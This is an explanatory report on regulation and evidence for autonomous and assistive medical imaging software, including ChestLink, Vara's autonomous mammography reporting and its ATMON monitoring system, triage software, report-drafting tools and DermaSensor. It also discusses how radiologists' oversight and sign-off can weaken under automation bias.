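Autonomous eye-screening software is meant largely for people who would otherwise miss their eye examination. In radiology, a specialist usually reads the image already, so autonomous software replaces that specialist. European certificates now permit software to report two kinds of image without a radiologist, chest X-rays since 2022 and screening mammograms since September 2026. In the United States, no comparable radiology product appears to have FDA authorisation.

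### How software gets a CE mark

To sell a medical device in the European Union, a manufacturer needs a CE mark, which shows that the device conforms to the Medical Device Regulation. Most makers of diagnostic software hire a notified body to examine their evidence and quality controls. Notified bodies are independent organisations designated by national authorities; the EU has no central agency like the FDA that decides on each product. Once a notified body issues a certificate, the manufacturer can sell the product in every member state.

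The public learns less from the EU's process than from the FDA's. The FDA published a summary of the IDx-DR trial, so outsiders can check the counts behind the main results. EU law requires a public summary of clinical performance only for implants and class III devices, and imaging software is rarely either.

Rule 11 of the regulation determines the risk class of most diagnostic software. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment starts in class IIa. It moves up to class IIb if those decisions could lead to a serious deterioration in health or to surgery, and to class III if they could lead to death or irreversible harm. Notified bodies have certified mammography software in class IIb, although a missed cancer can kill, which might seem to call for class III. MedTech Dive describes class IIb as medium to high risk.

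Rule 11 classifies software by the harm that a wrong decision could do, and a clinician's presence does not determine the class. Grand Challenge listed Vara's mammography software as class IIb when its stated purpose was only to help assess breast images, and the version that can report alone is also class IIb. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Annalise Enterprise CXR* describes an assistive chest X-ray tool used at a British hospital, and that tool is class IIb too. As in the United States, a buyer has to read the intended use to learn whether a product is assistive or autonomous.

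### Human oversight under the AI Act

A second law, the AI Act of 2024, will add duties. It treats an AI system as high-risk if the system is a product, or a safety component of one, that needs outside assessment under certain EU product laws. These include the Medical Device Regulation, so the Act treats most diagnostic imaging software as high-risk.

Article 14 of the Act requires manufacturers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Those people must be able to understand the system's limits, monitor how it works and stay aware of automation bias. They must also be able to disregard or reverse a result and stop the system.

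The article does not require a person to check every result. It allows the form of oversight to vary with the risk, the setting and the system's degree of autonomy. It requires people to confirm individual results only for remote biometric identification, where two people must verify a match before anyone acts on it. A screening programme could therefore argue that staff who monitor a whole site, and can switch the software off, provide enough oversight. But staff cannot overrule a result they never see, so a woman whose mammogram the software wrongly reports as normal would still receive a letter with the wrong result.

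No authority has had to settle this question yet, because the duty does not apply to medical devices until 2 August 2028. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed it by a year after delays in preparing technical standards and setting up assessment bodies. A device already on sale by the new date comes under the high-risk rules only if its manufacturer later significantly changes its design. Systems intended for public authorities, which may include software for publicly run screening programmes, must comply by 2 August 2030 even without such changes.

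The relationship between the two laws may also change before then. Under the 2026 amendments, the European Commission can limit some AI Act duties where device law already gives equivalent protection. Team-NB, an association of notified bodies, expects a single assessment to cover both laws. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, the Commission has also proposed making device law the main framework for medical AI. The Council of the European Union reports that the European Parliament aims to vote on its position on that proposal in early 2027.

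### ChestLink and normal chest X-rays

The Lithuanian company Oxipit obtained the first European certificate for autonomous radiology software in 2022. Its product, ChestLink, checks chest X-rays for 75 kinds of abnormality, as *AI Enters the Radiology Department* explains. It writes the report if it finds none and otherwise leaves the X-ray for a radiologist. ChestLink is listed on the certificate as a "computer assisted diagnostic medical device", according to Oxipit's *What is ‘autonomous reporting’ in medical imaging?*, although it issues some reports without a radiologist.

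A hospital introduces ChestLink in stages. Oxipit first runs the software on the hospital's past X-rays, which may go back a couple of years, to estimate how many normal ones it can recognise with high certainty. The company then checks how the software performs at the hospital before letting it report alone. Oxipit says ChestLink may automate 15 to 40% of daily chest X-ray reporting.

In a preprint that researchers in Finland released in July 2022, ChestLink analysed 10,000 chest X-rays of primary care patients. According to Oxipit, its sensitivity was 99.8%, its specificity was 36.4%, and it missed no critical findings. If these figures have their usual meaning and 700 of 1,000 X-rays were normal, ChestLink would clear about 255 of the normal X-rays and perhaps one of the 300 abnormal ones, removing about a quarter of the work. The claim about critical findings doesn't rule out other misses,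 and its value depends on which findings the researchers classed as critical.

Oxipit also tested ChestLink on more than 500,000 X-rays at pilot hospitals in the United States and five European countries. The tests took place in a supervised setting, according to Startup Reporter's *ChestLink AI Will See You Now*. Gediminas Peksys, Oxipit's chief executive, told DOTmed that the pilot sites had seen "zero clinically relevant errors". This is the company's own claim, and it covers only errors that someone noticed. Showing that errors are rare also requires checking many X-rays. If reviewers find no errors in 3,000 cleared X-rays, the true rate could still be as high as one in 1,000.

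Peksys expected fully autonomous use to begin in early 2023. In April 2026 the medical technology company Sectra completed its purchase of Oxipit, according to Sectra's *Oxipit*. AuntMinnie's *Sectra completes acquisition of AI firm Oxipit* describes ChestLink as Oxipit's flagship product. None of this shows how many patients have received a report that no radiologist checked, or what happened to them afterwards.

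### What Vara may report alone

On 2 September 2026, four years after ChestLink's certificate, Vara announced its own for what it calls autonomous triage. It was the first for breast imaging. The software may issue a report alone only in organised population screening, and only when it classifies an examination as clearly normal. The certificate does not cover women with symptoms or other diagnostic work, according to The Next Web's *Vara wins world’s first CE mark for AI that clears mammograms alone*.

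The second limit matters because a "normal" result is less reliable where cancer is more common. For example, a hypothetical filter might clear 58% of women without cancer and wrongly clear 2% of those with it. If 1% of the women have cancer, about one in 2,900 cleared examinations would belong to a woman with the disease. In a clinic for women with breast symptoms, where perhaps 10% have cancer, the figure would be about one in 260, or 11 times as high, even though the software is equally accurate in both places.

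Vara says that at least one radiologist, rather than the usual two, will read all other examinations. An earlier certificate lets the company's software act as an independent second reader, so a programme could combine the two products. The software would then report some mammograms alone, and the software and one radiologist would each read the rest.

### How the monitoring system works

Vara attributes the certificate largely to ATMON (Autonomous-Triage Monitoring), a system that supervises the software at each site. It has three jobs:

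1. It sets the site's operating point, the score below which an examination counts as clearly normal.
2. It watches for changes in mammography equipment, system health and daily performance signals, as well as in cancer detection and recall rates.
3. If these signals move outside set limits, it returns the site to full reading by radiologists.

Suppose a clinic replaces its mammography machines and the software gives the new images lower scores. With the old threshold, the share of examinations that the software classifies as normal might jump from 57% to 70%, although the women are no healthier. A monitoring system could detect the jump and stop the automatic reports until someone resets the threshold.

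*Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* describes a test of Google's mammography software in the British National Health Service. On 115,973 past mammograms, the software's sensitivity was 54.1%, against 43.7% for the first human reader. Both figures are low partly because the researchers followed the women for 39 months and counted cancers that appeared after the screening. When the researchers ran the software live at 12 sites, without letting it affect care, the new data differed enough from the past data that the software's threshold needed recalibration.

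A monitoring system has more trouble noticing missed cancers, the error that matters most. Consider a site that screens 20,000 women a year and lets the software report 57% of the examinations, or 11,400. In the German study, radiologists found one cancer for roughly every 5,800 "normal" tags, so at this site the software would miss about two cancers a year that a radiologist could have found. If the software got worse and that number doubled to four, the extra cancers would go unnoticed until the women developed symptoms or returned for their next screening. Recall and detection rates would not reveal them any sooner, because both come from the mammograms that radiologists still read. ATMON therefore has to rely on indirect signs of a rise in missed cancers, such as an unexplained change in the software's scores.

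Returning to full reading also depends on having enough radiologists. A programme that has adapted to half the workload may be unable to double it at short notice, and women would then wait longer for their results.

Vara says that ATMON draws on the company's experience of tracking every case since 2019. But its announcement doesn't include values for the limits that trigger a return to full reading, or any test of how quickly the system detects a fault. According to The Next Web, Vara has not named the notified body that assessed the product. Vara also presents ATMON as the human oversight that the AI Act requires. Automatic monitoring could support that oversight, but Article 14 requires people to carry it out, so whether ATMON is enough will depend largely on who receives its warnings and what they can do about them.

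### What the PRAIM study tested

Vara's main published evidence is PRAIM, the German study by Eisemann and colleagues. It took place at 12 screening sites with 119 radiologists between July 2021 and February 2023. The researchers analysed results from 461,818 of the 463,094 women screened, leaving out those with missing outcomes or cancelled examinations. Vara funded the study, as MedTech Dive reports, and its chief technology officer, Stefan Bunk, is a co-author.

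Two radiologists were responsible for each examination, and each could choose whether to use Vara's viewer. An examination belonged to the AI group if at least one of them used it. Only one radiologist used the viewer in 152,970 examinations, and both did in 107,769. The other 201,079 examinations formed the control group.

Because radiologists could choose which viewer to use, the control group ended up with a larger share of difficult cases. The worklist showed them, before they opened an examination, whether the software had tagged it "normal". Some read the "normal" ones in Vara's viewer and switched to their usual program for the rest, partly because Vara's viewer lacked some useful features. The researchers corrected for this imbalance by weighting the data, so that they compared examinations with the same tag and the same pair of radiologists.

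| Per 1,000 women | AI group | Control group | Relative difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancers found | 6.7 | 5.7 | +17.6% (+5.7 to +30.8) |
| Invasive cancers | 5.2 | 4.8 | +7.8% (−4.3 to +21.3) |
| DCIS | 1.4 | 0.8 | +67.6% (+29.6 to +116.8) |
| Recalls | 37.4 | 38.3 | −2.5% (−6.5 to +1.7) |

The correction makes a large difference. Before it, the AI group had 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women and the control group 6.0, while recalls were clearly higher with AI (44.5 against 38.4). In one of several checks on the method, the researchers looked for an effect where none should exist and found a difference of only 0.8%. This supports the result, but an observational study can't rule out hidden differences between the groups as well as a randomised trial can.

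More than half of the additional cancers were DCIS. As with the older mammography software, it isn't clear how many of these would have become dangerous. Eisemann and colleagues planned two to three years of follow-up to learn whether the women later had fewer cancers between screenings.

PRAIM tested assisted reading by two radiologists, but the certified product can issue a report with no radiologist at all. The Next Web pointed out this difference, which matters because radiologists in the study could correct the software. In the AI group, they sent 8,032 examinations that the software had tagged "normal" to a consensus conference and found 20 cancers among them. The software's alerts also led to 204 cancer diagnoses after a radiologist had first seen nothing suspicious.

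The researchers used the study's data to estimate what would have happened if nobody had read the "normal" examinations and each had been reported as normal. Cancer detection would still have been 16.7% higher than in the control group, and recalls would have been 15% lower. This is because radiologists had recalled 1,905 women in the AI group despite a "normal" tag, and only 20 of them had cancer. That is 95 recalls for each cancer, compared with about six for the group's other examinations. By this estimate, automation would spare many healthy women a recall and miss a small number of cancers.

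This is useful evidence for the certified product, but it is still a calculation. It counts a cancer as missed only if a radiologist found it, and the "normal" tag may have affected how carefully radiologists looked. In the control group, where neither radiologist used Vara's viewer to submit a report, radiologists found cancer in 2.3 of every 10,000 examinations that the software had rated normal, compared with 1.3 in the AI group. The gap may be due to chance or to how radiologists chose their cases, but it would also appear if the tag made them less watchful.

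The calculation also assumes that two radiologists would read all the other examinations, with the same help from the software as before, but Vara's certificate permits a programme to use one radiologist instead of two. Eisemann and colleagues wrote that guidelines should define a setting in which AI-supported reading could replace two human readers, and that researchers should evaluate it.

### Who decides whether a programme uses it

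The certificate allows Vara to sell the product, but it does not oblige any screening programme to use it. EU countries organise their own health services, and each can decide how many people must read a mammogram. In Germany, a binding national guideline requires two independent radiologists. A German site that let the software report alone would depart from that guideline, even though the product is lawful.

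Vara says that any introduction will follow national guidelines, and it does not expect programmes to switch immediately. It argues that the certificate gives guideline writers something to consider, since no such product existed before. They will have to answer different questions from the notified body's, such as how many missed cancers are acceptable in exchange for fewer recalls, what to tell women about who read their images, and whether enough radiologists would remain if the software had to stop.

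### The United States and the United Kingdom

As of early December 2026, the FDA appears not to have authorised any radiology software to report an image without a radiologist. The DeepHealth chest X-ray product it cleared in September is assistive. Aidoc and Harrison.ai have software that drafts radiology reports, and both have received the FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation, Harrison.ai in late November (*Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation* (2026)). The designation gives a company more contact with the agency and faster review, but not permission to sell. Even if authorised, Aidoc's product would leave final approval to the radiologist, according to AuntMinnie's *FDA grants Aidoc Breakthrough Device Designation for chest x-ray AI*.

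A company with an autonomous radiology product could not easily use the 510(k) route. The FDA defines all four CAD types as involving a clinician, so none of those products would be a natural predicate. The company would probably need a De Novo request, as IDx-DR did, or premarket approval.

In the United Kingdom, too, the main obstacle is the rules on use. Great Britain accepts CE-marked devices, and NHS hospitals already use several for chest X-rays. But qXR, one of the tools listed by the Royal College of Radiologists, is intended to support the decisions of radiologists and other licensed practitioners, and Annalise Enterprise CXR is intended for clinicians who interpret chest X-rays as part of their job.

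British radiation law also requires employers to ensure that staff record a clinical evaluation of each medical X-ray exposure and that those staff have suitable training. This rule seems to require a person, though not necessarily a radiologist, since trained radiographers also interpret images in Britain. A report on an X-ray that nobody has looked at is therefore hard to reconcile with it. The NHS breast screening programme normally uses two readers, and when it tested Google's software, it did not use the results in any woman's care.

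### The case against removing the radiologist

Two American radiology societies, the ACR and the RSNA, objected to autonomous AI in a 2020 letter to the FDA, after the agency held a workshop on imaging AI. Ridley, in *ACR, RSNA call on FDA to hold off on autonomous AI*, summarises their reasons. Scanners and imaging methods vary between hospitals, and published research suggested that many algorithms performed poorly when the patients varied too. There was also no established way to ensure that an algorithm would stay accurate over time. Finally, radiologists consider the patient's circumstances and notice unexpected findings, rather than only searching for one disease.

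The two societies asked the FDA to delay any route for autonomous radiology software until assistive tools were in wider use and had a record of safety under supervision. According to Diagnostic Imaging, they cited an ACR survey in which 93% of the radiologists who used AI said that its results were inconsistent, and 95% said they would not use it without a physician's review. Only 30% of radiologists used AI in clinical practice at the time, so these opinions came from a minority who were using early products.

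The societies did accept autonomous software that checks a scan for conditions other than the one that prompted it. When a patient has a scan after an accident, for example, software could also measure signs of emphysema, fatty liver or osteoporosis and send the results to the patient's medical team. Radiologists often see these conditions, but the findings can be overlooked in a long report. Because a radiologist also reads the scan, a software error does the patient less harm than it would if nobody else had read it.

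ATMON and ChestLink's trial period are meant to address the objections about equipment and accuracy over time. If site-by-site calibration and monitoring work as the companies describe, those objections are much weaker. Monitoring does less to address the objection about unexpected findings. ChestLink's list of 75 abnormalities partly addresses it, but a radiologist can recognise something that isn't on the list.

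Later statements have focused more on the conditions for autonomy. In January 2024 the American College of Radiology (ACR), the RSNA and the European, Canadian, and Australian and New Zealand societies issued joint guidance on radiology AI. It offers ways to monitor software and judge whether it might be suitable for autonomous use, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *Global societies issue statement on use of radiology AI*. Under this approach, developers might eventually justify autonomy with evidence. The ACR's council approved a practice parameter for imaging AI in 2026. Separately, the ACR's Data Science Institute published the technical framework for a registry that helps practices monitor their AI.

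The Royal Australian and New Zealand College of Radiologists (RANZCR) was firmer later in 2024. Its *AI used for treatment must have doctor oversight, says College* (2024) announced position statements on autonomous and generative AI and called for oversight by a specialist doctor. The college's president, John Slavotinek, agreed that AI could free specialists' time and help clear backlogs, according to AuntMinnie's *RANZCR urges radiology AI oversight*. But he argued that doctors remain responsible for keeping the tools safe, and asked members to supervise the tools closely. It is unclear whether monitoring a whole site would count as close supervision, and Article 14 leaves the same question open.

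Radiologists also have an interest in the outcome, because autonomous software could reduce demand for their work. Vara and Oxipit have the opposite interest. These interests are reasons to give published results more weight than statements from either side, though they don't make the arguments wrong.

### How much would autonomy relieve a shortage?

The main argument for autonomous reporting is that there are too few radiologists. European programmes have two radiologists read each mammogram, although nearly all are normal. Eisemann and colleagues add that guidelines now also recommend screening women in their forties and early seventies, which will increase the work. In the United States, the time outpatients wait for someone to interpret their scans more than doubled between 2014 and 2023, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Breakthrough Device Designation for AI That Drafts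 Radiology Reports* (2026).

As with eye screening, the argument for letting software report alone is strongest where patients would otherwise wait a long time or have no examination. It is weaker where two radiologists are available to read every mammogram, because neither would read the mammograms that the software clears.

Software can also save work without reporting images autonomously. The table shows how many human readings 100 mammograms would need if the software classified 57 of them as normal, the same share as in PRAIM.

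| Arrangement | Human readings per 100 mammograms | Mammograms that no one reads |
|---|---|---|
| Two radiologists for every mammogram | 200 | 0 |
| One radiologist and software for every mammogram | 100 | 0 |
| Software alone for 57, two radiologists for the rest | 86 | 57 |
| Software alone for 57, one radiologist for the rest | 43 | 57 |

Replacing one of the two readers with software saves 100 readings, and a person still looks at every image. Letting software report some images alone while two radiologists read the rest saves only slightly more, 114. Eisemann and colleagues likewise found the saving comparable to that in MASAI, a Swedish randomised trial in which software assigned each mammogram to one or two radiologists.

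Reading time would fall by less than the number of readings, because normal mammograms are quicker to read. In PRAIM, radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on an examination tagged "normal" and 67 seconds on the others. At those speeds, removing 57% of the examinations would save about 43% of the reading time, not counting the time saved by holding fewer consensus conferences.

Autonomy has a clear advantage over replacing one reader in only one arrangement, where a single radiologist reads everything the software does not clear. This would cut the number of readings by almost four fifths, but PRAIM did not test it, and the researchers' estimate of automation did not include it.

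## Which products fall between the two kinds?

Vara's software clearly acts alone on the mammograms it reports as normal. With some other products, a clinician looks at the image, but the software still strongly influences what happens to the patient. Triage software affects how long each patient waits, report-drafting software writes text that a radiologist may sign with few changes, and some tools are meant for clinicians with little training in the disease.

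### Triage software

Triage (CADt) software is assistive for diagnosis, since a clinician still reads every scan. But it changes the reading order autonomously, before anyone has looked at the images.

In this invented example, ten head CT scans, numbered in order of arrival, are waiting at 9:00, and one radiologist reads a scan every 10 minutes. Scans 4, 7 and 9 show bleeding in the brain. The software flags 7 and 9, misses 4 and wrongly flags 5. The radiologist reads the three flagged scans first and then the others in order.

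| Scan | Wait in order of arrival | Wait with triage |
|---|---|---|
| 4 (bleeding, missed) | 30 minutes | 60 minutes |
| 5 (no bleeding, false alarm) | 40 minutes | 0 minutes |
| 7 (bleeding, flagged) | 60 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 9 (bleeding, flagged) | 80 minutes | 20 minutes |
| Average for the three with bleeding | 57 minutes | 30 minutes |

The average wait for patients with bleeding falls by almost half, but the patient whose bleeding the software missed waits twice as long. The radiologist works no faster, so the ten patients still wait 450 minutes in total, and a shorter wait for one patient means a longer wait for others. Each newly flagged scan that arrives before the radiologist reaches scan 4 delays it by another 10 minutes.

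*Smart Chest X-ray Worklist Prioritization using Artificial Intelligence* (Baltruschat, Steinmeister and colleagues, 2020) simulated this effect for about a million chest X-rays, using working patterns from a German university hospital. The most urgent finding was pneumothorax, in which air leaks into the space around a lung and can make it collapse. The software detected 82% of these cases. The table shows the time from X-ray to report.

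| Reading order | Average, pneumothorax | Longest, pneumothorax | Average, normal X-rays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order of arrival | 80 minutes | 890 minutes | 80 minutes |
| Software's order | 36 minutes | 1,178 minutes | 114 minutes |
| Software's order with a limit on waiting | 39 minutes | 979 minutes | 114 minutes |

With perfect software, the longest wait for a pneumothorax was only 320 minutes, so the very long waits came from the software's errors. Raising the software's sensitivity to 95% increased the longest wait to 1,293 minutes, perhaps because more false alarms were ahead of the few cases it still missed.

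The limit on waiting moves any X-ray to the front of the queue after a set time. With the limit, the longest wait for X-rays showing congestion, a build-up of fluid in the lungs, was still 1,357 minutes, compared with 916 minutes when X-rays were read in order of arrival. Baltruschat and colleagues therefore overstate the limit's effect when they conclude that it solves the problem of missed cases.

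Triage software can also make patients wait longer if they have an emergency it was not designed to find. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (Mastrianni, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025), written entirely by FDA staff, simulated a radiologist reading brain scans with two triage programs. One looked for blocked arteries and the other for subdural bleeding, which collects beneath the brain's outer covering. Patients with either condition waited less, but patients with subarachnoid bleeding, another emergency, waited longer than they would have without any software, because neither program looked for it. Their waits were shortened only when the subdural program flagged their scans by mistake.

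False alarms make such delays worse. In a simpler version of the simulation with only the blocked-artery program, patients with subdural bleeding waited up to 15 minutes longer at the program's best threshold. The extra wait grew to about 50 minutes when the threshold was so low that the program flagged many healthy patients. The simulation had only one radiologist, and both the gains and the delays would probably be smaller with more.

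### Time saved in hospitals

Studies in hospitals have measured the benefit of triage more often than the harm. *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (Thompson, Fergus and colleagues, 2025) examined Aidoc's software for pulmonary embolism, a clot in the arteries of the lungs, at the University of Chicago. During working hours, the average time from scan to preliminary report for patients with a clot fell from 68.9 to 46.7 minutes. On nights, weekends and holidays, it fell from 44.8 to 42.0 minutes, a difference that could be due to chance. A queueing model predicted roughly this pattern, because moving a scan ahead saves little time when the queue is short.

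These averages include patients whose clots the software missed, so they cannot show how long those patients waited. The researchers also had to exclude almost a third of the scans because staff had entered a completion time later than the time of the report.

Another Aidoc product saved no time in a test on nearly 10,000 head scans at the University of Alabama at Birmingham, according to Radiology Business' *AI triage system fails to improve radiologist performance or turnaround times*. Reports on scans with bleeding took an average of 147.1 minutes without the software and 149.9 minutes with it, according to AuntMinnie's *Does AI actually improve radiologists' diagnostic performance for ICH?*.

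The most urgent patients may not gain the most. The *Systematic Review of Artificial Intelligence for Abnormality Detection in High-volume Neuroimaging* describes one study in which the average time to report a flagged scan fell from 674 to 70 minutes for outpatients and from 390 to 352 minutes for inpatients. The time did not change significantly for emergency patients, probably because radiologists were already reading their scans promptly. The review found two studies of software that reordered brain scans before reading, and neither had examined the harm to patients whose scans were left unflagged. Mastrianni and colleagues knew of no earlier work that measured the delay for these patients, although Baltruschat's simulation had covered part of the question.

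### Triage for several diseases at once

Newer products look for several emergencies on the same scan. In November 2025, the company a2z Radiology AI received FDA clearance for software that covers seven conditions on CT scans of the abdomen and pelvis, according to Imaging Technology News' *FDA Grants Clearance to a2z Radiology AI for Unified-Triage* (2025). It looks for:

- a blocked small bowel
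- acute inflammation of the gallbladder
- acute inflammation of the pancreas
- acute inflammation of pouches in the bowel wall (diverticulitis)
- a kidney swollen with urine
- free air in the abdomen
- an aortic aneurysm that has not ruptured

The company says that five of these had no triage software on the US market before.

A longer list of conditions leaves fewer emergencies at the back of the queue, but it will never cover everything. Appendicitis, for example, is not among the seven. A longer list also produces more false alarms. If a product checked for seven conditions with a specificity of 95% for each, and its errors were independent, it would flag about 30% of the patients who had none of them (1 − 0.95⁷). The 95% is hypothetical because the company's announcement contained no accuracy figures.

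The hospital must also decide the order in which to read the flagged scans. Free air can mean that the bowel has burst, while an unruptured aneurysm is often less urgent. In the simulation by Mastrianni and colleagues, ranking flagged scans by urgency saved more time for patients with the most urgent condition than reading them in order of arrival, but patients lower in the ranking waited longer.

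Other workflows are "triage" only in the word's older sense, in which some images may go unread. In *Evaluating an AI-assisted triage workflow for retinal diseases*, ophthalmologists review only the photographs that the software flags. Sensitivity fell for both diabetic retinopathy and age-related macular degeneration. A patient the software misses never gets a reading, rather than getting a delayed one, so the software is autonomous for every photograph it doesn't flag.

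### Software that drafts the report

A CADe mark points to one place on an image, and the radiologist then writes the report. Drafting software writes a report on the whole examination, including the parts that look normal. A draft for a chest X-ray might describe a shadow in the left lung and add that the heart is a normal size and there is no pneumothorax.

These statements of normality change how an error reaches the patient. If CADe software fails to mark a small pneumothorax, the radiologist still has to decide what to write about the lungs and may notice it then. If a draft already contains the words "no pneumothorax", the radiologist has to find the abnormality and delete the sentence, or the error stays in the signed report.

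Software that drafts radiology reports is assistive if the radiologist interprets the image before signing, but a signed report looks the same whether the radiologist studied the image for two minutes or glanced at it.

Cognita, Aidoc and Harrison.ai each received the FDA's Breakthrough Device Designation for their drafting software in 2026, but the designation does not allow them to sell it. Cognita's chest X-ray product was reportedly the first generative AI model in radiology to receive the designation (Hall, 2026, *Generative Vision Language Model for Chest X-Ray Gets FDA’s Breakthrough Device Designation*). In June, Imaging Technology News reported the designation of Aidoc's First Read, which is also for chest X-rays. Harrison.ai's software also uses earlier images and the patient's history. According to *Harrison.ai Receives FDA Breakthrough Device Designation*, 16% of devices with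 the designation have received marketing authorisation.

The companies' own figures are promising but preliminary. Cognita's parent company cites an 18% gain in efficiency. Harrison.ai reports that showing radiologists a draft cut their reporting time by 49% in a pilot study. It also says its drafts contained, on average, 63% of the abnormalities an unaided radiologist had missed. Neither set of figures measures how many of the software's own errors would remain in the signed reports.

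### How accurate are the drafts?

On average, software's draft reports can come close to radiologists' reports. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation*, a systematic review, describes a large study in which readers rated chest X-ray reports from both sources. Readers accepted the software's reports in 70.5% of ratings and the radiologists' in 73.3%. They found omissions in the software's reports in 18.5% of ratings and in the radiologists' in 17.8%. The software and the radiologist could correct each other if they miss different things, but if the radiologist relies on the draft, the signed report may contain the software's omissions.

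The most useful evidence from routine care comes from Northwestern Medicine, a hospital system in the Chicago area. *Efficiency and Quality of Generative AI–Assisted Radiograph Reporting* (Huang, Wittbrodt and colleagues, 2025) compared 11,980 X-ray reports that radiologists wrote from AI drafts with the same number written before the drafts were introduced. The average time per report fell by 15.5%, from 189 to 160 seconds. Other radiologists reviewed 800 of the reports without knowing which had started as AI drafts and found no significant difference in accuracy.

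The radiologists usually edited the drafts. Their changes equaled 31% of the draft's word count in the median chest X-ray report and 63% in the median report for other X-rays. They later issued corrections or additions to 17 reports written with AI and 16 written without it. These similar counts are reassuring, but corrections cover only errors that someone noticed, and a sample of 800 could be too small to show a slight increase in serious errors.

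Huang and colleagues separately tested whether the drafts could identify unexpected pneumothoraxes that needed urgent attention. They ran the test on 97,651 X-rays without showing clinicians the alerts. The system flagged 24 of 33 such cases. Radiologists had described eight of the other nine as small, suspected or uncertain, so these were hard cases. But all nine drafts wrongly said there was no significant pneumothorax, leaving the radiologist to find and remove the error.

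*The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting* (2024) tested this kind of checking more directly. Researchers used the language model GPT-4 to produce simulated drafts and put one to three errors in half of them. Average reporting time fell from 573 to 435 seconds, with no significant difference in clinically important errors in the final reports. But the experiment had only three readers, so it could easily have missed a real increase in those errors.

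Some studies add a further check. In *From Bench to Bedside* (2025), junior radiologists edited AI drafts of chest X-ray reports, and a senior radiologist then revised and finalised them. In 52.7% of cases, three or more experts preferred the AI-assisted report to one that a different junior radiologist had written unaided. These results may not apply to a hospital where only one person edits and signs the report.

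Drafts may save more time for CT, where one examination contains many images. In *NV-Reason-CT* (2026), radiologists reported needing an average of 13 minutes per scan with a draft and 26 without. The researchers describe these figures as preliminary perceptions and call for separate studies of accuracy and safety.

### DermaSensor and the non-specialist

Some assistive tools are for clinicians who would otherwise send the patient to a specialist for a diagnosis. One is DermaSensor, a handheld device for suspicious skin lesions. It shines light into the skin and analyses the spectrum that scatters back, so it is not strictly imaging software, but it raises the same question about the value of a clinician's review.

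The FDA authorised DermaSensor through the De Novo route in January 2024. The agency's summary, reproduced in Innolitics' *DEN230008 · Dermasensor, Inc*, limits it to physicians who are not dermatologists and patients aged 40 or older. The physician must already suspect skin cancer, and uses the device to help decide whether to refer the patient to a dermatologist. The device displays "Monitor" or "Investigate Further", and gives a score from 1 to 10 with "Investigate Further". The physician must not use it for screening or rely on its result alone.

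The main trial included 1,579 lesions from 1,005 people. Biopsies showed that 224 of the lesions were cancers or highly abnormal moles. In a separate reader study, 108 primary care physicians looked at photographs of 50 lesions with and without the device's results.

| | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Device alone, main trial | 95.5% | 20.7% |
| Primary care physicians, main trial | 83.0% | 54.2% |
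| Physicians without the device, reader study | 82.0% | 44.2% |
| Physicians with the device, reader study | 91.4% | 32.4% |

The device finds more cancers mainly by calling most lesions suspicious. In the trial, only about one in six of its positive results was correct. Ten of its 291 negative results were wrong, and five of those ten patients had melanoma, the most dangerous of the cancers it looks for. The FDA accepted the low specificity because missing a cancer is worse than an unnecessary referral and physicians would weigh the result with other information.

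Physicians in the reader study rejected some of the device's false alarms, since their specificity with the device was higher than that of the device alone in the trial. But they also followed some of its mistakes. In another reader study, 77 physicians decided whether to refer each patient, then decided again after seeing the device's result. For patients with cancer, they changed 248 decisions from not referring to referring, but also reversed 49 correct referrals.

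Physicians can independently review the device's result only to a limited extent. They can examine the lesion and form an opinion, but they cannot read the light spectrum to see why the device disagrees. Scanning again doesn't settle the disagreement either, because in a repeatability study a second scan agreed with a negative result only 46% of the time. The physician's review is therefore a second opinion, and in the trial physicians missed more cancers than the device did.

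DermaSensor still counts as assistive if the physician is qualified to decide whether to refer the patient, and does so after examining the lesion. Primary care physicians make such decisions every day. But patients have less protection against error after a "Monitor" result. A dermatologist may examine the lesion and take a biopsy after "Investigate Further", whereas a physician who already suspected cancer may drop that suspicion after "Monitor", and no specialist sees the patient. If physicians routinely deferred to negative results, the device would in effect be autonomous for the patients who received them.

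Dermatology Times reports that in a later study of 178 lesions in rural clinics, the device had a sensitivity of 90%, compared with 40% for the clinicians' usual care. Clinicians who miss that many cancers have the most to gain from the device but are the least able to catch its errors.

### When a signature may be only a formality

The same concern applies to a specialist who has the skill to check the software but little time. If radiologists sign nearly every draft after a glance, patients depend on the software's accuracy much as they would if it worked alone. But the manufacturer may have tested the software, chosen its operating point and written its label assuming that someone would check its output. Calling the software assistive would then hide the risk and let the hospital skip the precautions it would take with an autonomous tool.

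*Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026) shows how quickly radiologists can sign off reports when software helps them. In the study, at Changi General Hospital in Singapore, eight radiologists reported 1,054 chest X-rays unaided. At least four weeks later, they reported the same X-rays with software that sorted the queue and suggested findings for the report. The median time from opening an X-ray to finalising its report fell from two minutes to 32 seconds. For X-rays in the "normal" category, it fell to 12 seconds.

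The radiologists removed at least one suggested finding in 46.7% of cases, so they were not simply approving whatever they saw, but they added a finding in only 3.1%. The software may have missed very little, or the radiologists may have overlooked what it missed, since rejecting a suggestion on the screen is easier than searching the image for a missing one. The study did not measure accuracy, so it cannot show which explanation is right. The radiologists may also have been faster partly because they had seen the X-rays before.

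Defenders of sign-off can reply that a signature adds something even when the text stays the same. A radiologist may know that the patient had surgery yesterday, compare the image with an earlier one, or call the doctor who ordered it. At Northwestern, 22 of the 78 urgent pneumothorax flags were false, and someone had to tell them from the real ones. The signature also makes a named person answerable for the report, which gives that person a reason to check it and other doctors someone to question. Frequent agreement does not prove carelessness, because if 95% of drafts are correct, a careful radiologist should leave the findings in 95% of them unchanged.

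This reply is right about agreement, but context and accountability protect the patient only if the radiologist looks closely enough to use them. Knowing whom to question after a missed cancer does not make the diagnosis any earlier. A wrong suggestion can also affect how the radiologist reads the image. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that in one mammography experiment, false "normal" results from AI cut readers' median sensitivity from 71% to 39%.

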